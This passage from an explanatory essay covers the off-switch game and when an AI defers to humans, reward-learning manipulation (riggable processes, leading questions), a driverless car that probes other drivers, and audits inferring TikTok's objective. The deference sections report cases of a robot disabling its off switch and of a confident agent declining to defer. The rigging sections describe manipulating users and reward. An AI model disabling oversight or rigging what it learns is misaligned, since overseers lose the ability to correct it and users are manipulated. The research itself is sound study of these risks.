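Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decision depends strongly on what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. At one extreme, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool is certain about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with safety, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

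If the robot is certain, $\sigma$ is zero and any chance of a human mistake makes deferring worse than not deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot will defer to a human of limited rationality only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, because in the paper's simulations this made the robot less useful as well as more willing to defer. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

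The off switch is also the robot's only source of information in this game. The researchers warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Neth argues that one reason such an agent might not defer is that it might not value learning, because it might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that works with ranges of probabilities, and by their own standards both kinds sometimes do better to refuse free information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. According to Neth, even a small chance of this means there is some situation in which the agent should turn down information.

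The second reason is that the agent might not expect to learn what people really want. It could mishear Alice, or she could be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and the assistant is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. If she would, the booking is worth 45 on average, and if not, −5. The value of doing as she says is

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

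This is less than the 40 from booking without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

The assistant in this example still satisfies every condition of Good's theorem. With an error rate of 2%, listening to Alice and then choosing freely would be worth 40, the same as not listening, because the assistant would book regardless of what she said. Doing as she says would be worth slightly less. Good's theorem covers an agent that chooses freely after listening, so it doesn't cover an assistant that defers to Alice.

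The strength of the second objection depends on the agent's confidence. With the original range of −40 to 60, deferring is worth $18 - 26\epsilon$, so the assistant should defer unless Alice's answers are wrong more than about 31% of the time. The delivery robot would still give up as much as $0.4 - \epsilon$ to meet the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also allowed for human mistakes, so the limits of deference were already clear.

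In Neth's example, an assistant that is rightly 90% confident serves Alice better by not deferring, but this is dangerous if its confidence is misplaced. The off switch was supposed to protect people from a badly specified goal. Neth argues that it works only if designers specify the prior well, which may be as hard as specifying the goal. He borrows another example from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. An agent that was sure enough of this plan might carry it out without asking.

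### A car that tests other drivers

An agent can also value information too much. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues programmed a simulated driverless car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. It could do this by nudging into the driver's lane, braking in front of them or inching into a junction.

The car begins with a probability $b_t$ that the driver is attentive. For each manoeuvre, it predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted one would react, using models in which the distracted driver cares less about avoiding collisions. It then chooses the manoeuvre with the highest expected value of

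$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

observes the reaction, updates its belief and plans again. The first two terms are the information gain. The last is the reward for the car's task, including avoiding collisions, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the same choices, so one can also read the objective as task reward plus $1/\lambda$ times information gain. If a manoeuvre would yield 0.5 units of information, the car will give up as much as 0.5 units of task reward for it when $\lambda$ is 1, and as much as 5 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by experiment.

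Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in a driving simulator, paying attention in some drives and playing a phone game in others. Averaged over drives in which the car tested the driver and drives in which it only watched, its estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 66% when they were attentive and 34% when they were distracted. Testing moved the estimates significantly closer to the truth in both cases (p < 0.0001). The car also backed off from distracted drivers by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply or reversing out of the junction.

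The study shows that testing people gives a better estimate of their state, but not that the car drove better as a result. As with the shop that hid a customer's favourite product, the car was rewarded for reducing entropy whether or not the answer would change what it did next. Other drivers bore the risk, rather than the car's passengers. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether drivers would accept being tested, and that a test could make a defensive driver aggressive.

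Later work has looked for limits on such tests. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a car that tested drivers made better progress with almost no near-misses when it had space or was moving slowly. When it was close to the other car and moving fast, it had significantly more near-misses than a guided version of the method, which waited for the other driver to cross. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) restricts its tests so that the average loss in the worst cases stays within a limit. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) treats a lane change as two-way communication, since the other driver is also learning about the car.

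### When the question changes the answer

The example of the delivery robot that sought out the user assumed that the user's answer would reveal a wish they already had. Suppose a correct delivery to the home is worth 1 and a correct delivery to the office is worth 0.7, because the office is further away. The robot can ask "Home or office?", which everyone answers truthfully, or "Home, as usual?", to which 95% of users will say yes, including most of those who want the office.

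If the robot counts whatever the user says as their wish, the neutral question is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 and the leading one is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.985, so it will ask the leading question. If it treats the answer as evidence of a wish that doesn't depend on the wording, it will ask the neutral question, because the leading one is worth only 0.6 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.635. Most users who want their parcel delivered to the office wouldn't get it there if the robot asked the leading question.

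Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of this problem. A learning process assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. It is unriggable if, from any earlier point $h_m$, the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow. The agent can then expect to learn something, but it can't expect to push the result in a direction it chooses. With the leading question, the delivery robot could raise the expected share of "home" from 60% to 95%, so its learning process was riggable.

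A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that it only gathers evidence about some fact $\mu$ that the agent can't affect:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The paper's main example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treat the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
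|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is independent of the other's | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last case, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and learns nothing. If going to the mother takes away 1 unit of reward, the child will still go to her, because it gets 9 instead of 1, even though the trip only lowers the reward for a banker or a doctor.

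In the middle case, the child can't tilt the odds, but when the parents disagree, the "right" career depends on whom the child asks. Armstrong's later post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that such cases generally become riggable if the agent gets extra information. For example, if the child overhears that the mother favours banking, asking her is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 5.5.

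Manipulation is possible even without extra information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can change this so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that the reward is for a white victory stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

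### The exchange over value of information

Armstrong discussed these ideas in 2018 with a commenter on his post *Reward function learning*. The commenter proposed that an AI system learn a person's values from labelled examples and ask for the labels with the highest value of information. This is active learning in its simplest form, and the commenter thought it would help people sort out their preferences without manipulating them much.

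Armstrong replied that when a system asks about someone's preferences, the system learns something, and the person both learns about themselves and forms new preferences. Nobody can cleanly separate these three effects. He thought a series of highly informative questions could therefore be very manipulative, and might end, for example, with the person agreeing to a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure.

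The commenter answered that a question has little value if the system can already predict the answer. If it assigns a very low probability to our wanting a lobotomy, it won't ask. If it is uncertain, we want it to ask. If it is confident and wrong, "we have lost", so the task is to prevent confident errors. A system that updates properly also can't expect any series of questions to shift its estimate in a particular direction on average. Armstrong pointed out that this last condition was his definition of an unriggable process.

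The commenter's condition removes the incentive to steer people towards a known answer, but the chess program shows that this isn't enough. The commenter also wanted the system to leave the manipulative effects of its questions out of its predictions. A delivery robot built this way would predict that 60% of users will say "home" however it phrased the question. It would have no reason to either choose or avoid the leading question, and it would treat the biased answers as accurate. It would also overvalue questions about things that people have never considered. If someone made up an answer on the spot, the robot would record a full bit of information about a preference that didn't exist before.

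Armstrong prefers a counterfactual rule, under which the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy of only learning. For the delivery robot, this could be the reward function learned from the user's answer to the neutral question, so the robot would gain nothing by asking the leading one. Defining that policy is difficult because someone has to decide which questions are neutral. Even an uninfluenceable process can learn the wrong thing, since "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and "ask the infant" both meet the definition.

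### Preferences that a system can influence

Armstrong's stronger condition requires a fact about what people want that the system can't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ that can change over time, partly because of what the system does.

Suppose a listener rates jazz at 6 and pop at 4, and a month of pop would change these ratings to 3 and 9. The music service should play jazz if it goes by the listener's present ratings, and pop if it goes by the later ones. More information about the listener doesn't settle which ratings to use, because the service would have to choose between them even if it had both sets exactly.

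The paper compares eight natural ways of making that decision. Each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. It also shows that existing alignment methods, which assume fixed preferences, can reward a system for questionable influence when preferences change. In the example, the listener would play more pop after the service tried a month of it, and the service's records wouldn't show whether it had discovered that taste or created it.

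## Inferring a feed's objective from outside

Outsiders can see what a service's feed shows, but not the service's records or what its system predicted or tried to maximise, so they have to infer the objective from the items shown. Several research teams have tried this with TikTok, whose "For You" page recommends an endless series of short videos.

### Counting TikTok's exploratory videos

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, tried to measure how much of the feed was exploration. They used viewing histories that 347 people had requested from TikTok under European data protection law and donated to research. They analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of the 220 people who had seen at least that many.

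They labelled a video "exploit" if it met at least one of seven conditions, such as these:

- It had the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos.
- It shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had marked as a favourite.

Every other video got the label "explore".

To estimate how many videos meet these conditions by chance, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled the videos between users, keeping each at the same position in the feed. In the shuffled feeds, 20% of videos still counted as exploit, compared with at least 50% in the real ones. Five automated accounts, which skipped, watched, liked and followed with fixed probabilities, averaged 31%. After allowing for the 20% expected by chance, the researchers concluded that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of a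 user's first thousand videos.

Subtracting the full 20 points overcorrects, because chance matches add to the count only among videos that the system didn't choose to fit the user's interests. If 37.5% of videos were personalised and a fifth of the rest matched by chance, 50% of all videos would match, and subtracting 20 points would give 30% instead of 37.5%.

A bigger problem is that the labels measure how similar a video is to what the user has already watched, not why the system chose it. A recommender may pick a video because people with similar histories liked it. If the video shares no hashtag with anything this user has watched, it would be labeled "explore", although the system was showing its best guess. A tenth cooking video wouldn't get that label, although it could be a test of whether the user likes baking. Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of TikTok's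 real reasons. They suggest that the unmatched videos may help the system learn users' interests, or may keep people on the app by offering something different. The second reason doesn't require the system to learn anything.

The study also found that users with the highest exploit shares had liked 14% of their videos, while those with the lowest had liked 3%. The researchers took this as a sign that likes drive personalisation. But a like can cause a later video to be labelled "exploit", so some of the difference comes from the labelling rule.

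### Why the findings age quickly

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat this study and an earlier one, Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022). The work took about nine person-months. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code didn't work, and TikTok changed its page structure several times during the replication. TikTok also banned five of the automated accounts towards the end and 15 more afterwards.

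The new accounts ran in January and February 2025. Some of them liked videos with popular hashtags such as "food", "cat" and "love", or watched these videos for longer. About 36% of the videos they saw had one of the hashtags. Others liked videos by 30 popular creators, who made only 6% of the videos those accounts saw. Mosnar and colleagues consider the 36% similar to the earlier range of 30% to 50%, but this is weak evidence that TikTok explores as much as it used to, because the two figures measure different things and a feed with no personalisation would also include many videos with these popular hashtags.

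In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman found that following a creator had the strongest effect on TikTok's feed. In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or its recommender may never have received the follows from the 2025 accounts, in which case they couldn't have affected the feed under any algorithm. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data for those accounts, the viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only through the website.

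How similar two feeds appear also depends on the measure used. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, US feeds were about ten times as similar to each other as they were to the feeds of most accounts outside the United States. By a looser measure, US feeds were 80% to 90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to the feeds of those foreign accounts.

Hashtags are also a poor guide to content. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) note that "#reddye" appears on videos about hair dye and about food colouring. They used an AI model to analyse the pictures and sound of 2.65 million videos from 100 donated histories, and sorted the videos into 100 topics. On a typical day, a user spent about half of their viewing time on five topics. Over 160 days, the top five accounted for only 22%. They conclude that the feed exploits a few interests each day but keeps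 changing them, which amounts to exploration in the long run. Changes in users' moods, or in what was popular, could produce the same pattern. The data also predate TikTok's acquisition by a US entity and its new terms of service of January 2026, so they may not describe the current feed.

### How an observer misreads exploration

Even if an auditor could label every video correctly, the feed's goal would still be difficult to work out. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed behaviour is close to the best way of reaching the goal, but this assumption fails when the system is exploring.

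In the earlier example, a user has a 40% chance of being keen on message B. To find out whether they are, the system sends B, which has an expected response rate of 45%, instead of A, which has 50%. An observer who knows these rates, and assumes that the system always sends the best message for today's goal, has to explain the choice of B some other way. The obvious explanation is that the system places extra value on B's content, worth at least 5 percentage points of response rate, perhaps because an advertiser is paying for it.

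Looking at more messages doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the system sends 11 messages to each of 1,000 such users. Everyone gets B first. The 450 who respond get B ten more times, and the other 550 get A from then on. B makes up 5,500 of the 11,000 messages, or half, so an observer who looks only at the totals would conclude that the system has no preference. The order of the messages is more informative, because nobody who ignored B gets it again.

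*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes the underlying mistake as confusing reward with value. Reward is what a choice brings now, and value also includes what the choice is expected to lead to. When ten more messages will follow, trying B has the lower reward but the higher value.

The mistake can do serious harm if someone builds a new system around the inferred goal. In one experiment that Van Roy recounts, people compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An AI system trained on their choices learned to treat the top of the ladder as a goal in itself, and stayed there. A system trained to copy a feed's apparent preference for B might similarly keep sending B to people who ignore it.

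One remedy is to model people's choices as depending on the rewards within a clip plus the expected value of the situation at its end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $V(s_T)$ is the value of the final situation. The method learns both from the choices, but it is harder to apply to a feed because the value of the situation after a video depends on what the system has learned about the user, which outsiders can't see.

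### Inferring goals from a system that is still learning

Some methods don't assume that the observed system already acts optimally. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that the system is optimizing for some reward and getting better at it. A learner's mistakes can be useful because they show what to avoid.

To calculate the reward, the method needs a more specific model of how the learner improves. If $\pi_1$ is the learner's old policy, its new policy $\pi_2$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

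$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

$Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ is the total payoff the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to its old policy $\pi_1$, including a bonus for acting unpredictably. $\alpha$ sets how random the learner's choices are. An observer who knows the old and new policies, $\alpha$ and how the environment works can work backward to a reward function that has the same best policy as the true one.

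In a small grid world, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72. The observer inferred the reward from these policies and reached 5.68, the highest possible score. In a harder test, the observer saw only samples of 1,000 moves after each update. It still outscored three of the four kinds of learner and scored slightly below the fourth (3.65 against 3.99).

These learners explore by acting partly at random, rather than by choosing actions for the information they provide. If a feed tried B to learn about the user and then dropped it, the method would probably treat the trial as a mistake the feed later corrected. It would identify the message the feed came to prefer, but not why the feed tried B. Related methods need even more inside information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses the parameters of each successive policy, and *Inverse Reinforcement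 Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires information about how fast the learner learns.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, try to recover how a decision-maker's beliefs changed as well as its goal. They model it as using a form of Thompson sampling. The observer sees the options and the choices but not the outcomes the decision-maker learned from, so the method has to fill these in:

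1. It guesses the goal and the decision-maker's initial beliefs.
2. It generates many possible sets of outcomes, giving more weight to those that would explain the choices. Each set implies a history of beliefs, through Bayes' rule.
3. It adjusts the guesses to fit these outcomes and the choices better, and repeats the process.

A second version doesn't assume Bayes' rule, only that beliefs tend to change smoothly.

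The researchers applied this second version to US records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. They found that two blood measures, creatinine and INR, became much more important in choosing patients during the 2000s. In 2002, the transplant system had introduced a severity score that relies heavily on both. Their importance then fell as more patients got exceptions from the score, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method used no information about the score's introduction, the exceptions or the cap. However, a third measure in the score, bilirubin, didn't become more important until 2008, and the researchers could only suggest reasons for the delay.

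In simulations, they could compare the estimated beliefs with the true ones. The table shows the average error.

| Simulated decision-maker | Method that assumes a fixed goal | Bayesian version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Thompson sampling | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |

The new methods did better in each case, but there were only five runs. For Thompson sampling, the fixed-goal method's error had a standard error of 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The smooth version's advantage in the second row is much clearer.

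Hüyük and colleagues say they don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions. Their model also includes no reward for learning. If a feed had such a reward, the method would have to attribute the feed's exploratory choices to features of the videos, which is the same mistake as concluding that the system's objective favors message B.

There are also limits that no method can overcome. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming its latest choice is the best. But the observer can't be sure of recovering the payoffs, however long they watch. For example, if message A has a higher response rate than message B, a system will settle on A whether B's rate is 45% or 10%.

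An observer can infer more if the learner eventually chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the option's payoff and $\beta$ is a known constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 per point and the system sends A three times as often as B, A's payoff must be $\ln 3/0.1$, or about 11 points, higher than B's. A minimum probability for every option, like the one in HeartSteps, would distort this calculation.

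### Learning as a means or as an end

Showing that a system sends B to learn about the user doesn't settle what its objective is. If its apparent objective is to get responses, that may also be its actual objective, since a trial of B can increase the total number of responses. Alternatively, the designer may have rewarded learning in itself, as with the shop that hid a customer's favourite product. One formula covers both cases. The system picks the message $m$ with the highest

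$$E[\text{responses now}] + E[\text{later responses}] + \lambda\,IG(m),$$

where $IG(m)$ is the information gain. If $\lambda$ is zero, learning matters only because it improves later choices. If $\lambda$ is positive, learning is also an end.

The difference is clearest on the last message, when there are no later responses to improve. A system with $\lambda = 0$ therefore sends A. B loses 5 points but yields 0.18 bits, so a system with $\lambda$ above about 27.5 points per bit still sends B.

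An auditor can also tell the two apart by how the system behaves once it knows enough. A system that learns only in order to choose better stops sending worse messages when no likely response would change its choice. The shop kept sending them past that point but eventually stopped too, so an auditor who checks only whether they stop, and not when, could miss the difference.

Neither system has a reason to send B if the response won't be recorded, because the system couldn't learn from it. An advertiser who pays for B to reach people doesn't need the response to be recorded.

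| Why the system sends B | Once the useful answer is known | On the last message | If it knows that nobody will record the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| To improve later choices for this user | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Its objective rewards information | May continue | Continues | Stops |
| It uses Thompson sampling | Becomes rare | Continues | Continues |
| It varies messages at a fixed rate | Continues | Continues | Continues |
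| An advertiser pays for B | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Thompson sampling ignores how many messages remain and whether responses will be recorded. So if a system sends B as the last message, or when the response won't be recorded, that doesn't prove it has an objective other than learning to choose better.

### What an outside auditor could test

An auditor can check whether unusual videos become rarer as the feed collects more data on a user. Automated accounts suit this test because their tastes can stay fixed. One group of accounts could finish only cooking videos while another finished videos at random. If the feed explores to learn people's tastes, it should show the first group fewer videos on other topics over time. But the same would happen if the feed never explored and just made fewer mistakes as it learned. The result is more informative if those videos don't become rarer,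 because learning the user's taste then can't be the only reason the feed shows them.

In Vombatkere and colleagues' audit of TikTok, the exploit share was roughly stable from about the hundredth video to the thousandth, and Masood and colleagues found that topics kept changing for months. TikTok may be tracking changes in users' tastes, or testing the quality of new videos, which it must keep doing as videos are added. Variety may also keep people watching in the short term. Masood and colleagues found that people like changes of topic, so even a feed designed only to keep them watching today would vary its topics.

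Testing whether exploration falls as fewer interactions remain is much harder. An auditor can tell a chat assistant that a conversation is about to end, but has no obvious way to tell a feed that a user is leaving. The auditor would need to compare users who have different amounts of time left but about whom the system has learned equally much. Comparing one user's early and late videos isn't enough, because the system has also learned more about that user by the end. The test also works only for exploration meant to benefit the same user later. A departing viewer's reaction to a new video is still useful for everyone else's recommendations, and a company that sells profiles of its users would also have reason to keep testing those who are about to leave.

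An auditor could test whether the feed's exploration depends on which responses are recorded by running matching accounts on TikTok's website, where likes and follows are missing from the user's data, and in its mobile app, where they appear. But TikTok records viewing on both, so the feed could still learn from every video. The recommender may also have received likes and follows that are missing from the user's data. And if the system doesn't take into account which responses it will receive, the test would find no difference between the accounts even if the feed explores.

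Random variation complicates all these tests. Boeker and Urman ran pairs of identical accounts that only scrolled, and 66% to 70% of the posts differed within a pair. TikTok told users that it deliberately mixes in different kinds of video and interrupts repetitive patterns. An auditor therefore needs many accounts in each group, but Mosnar and colleagues usually had one pair for each condition. Boeker and Urman also saw sudden changes around weekends, which they attributed to software updates. In a single account, such a change could be mistaken for the end of an experiment.

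Commercial motives can be just as hard to rule out. About one in four videos in the 2025 audit was an advertisement. An auditor can exclude labeled advertisements, but undisclosed promotion is harder to spot. When a video appears often for a while and then stops, an outside auditor can't tell from this pattern whether an advertiser's budget ran out or the platform had learned enough about a new video.

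An auditor with the platform's cooperation could do much better. They could check the ranking formula to see whether uncertainty or payment raises a video's score, and the logs to see what the system predicted before each choice. The platform could also stop using the responses of a random group of users and configure the ranking system to account for this. Videos that the system had shown only to learn from those users should then disappear from their feeds. Removing the responses from the training data without adjusting the ranking system would instead test whether the feed learns from them, which, as the sleep reminders suggest, it can do even when nobody chose the video for that purpose.
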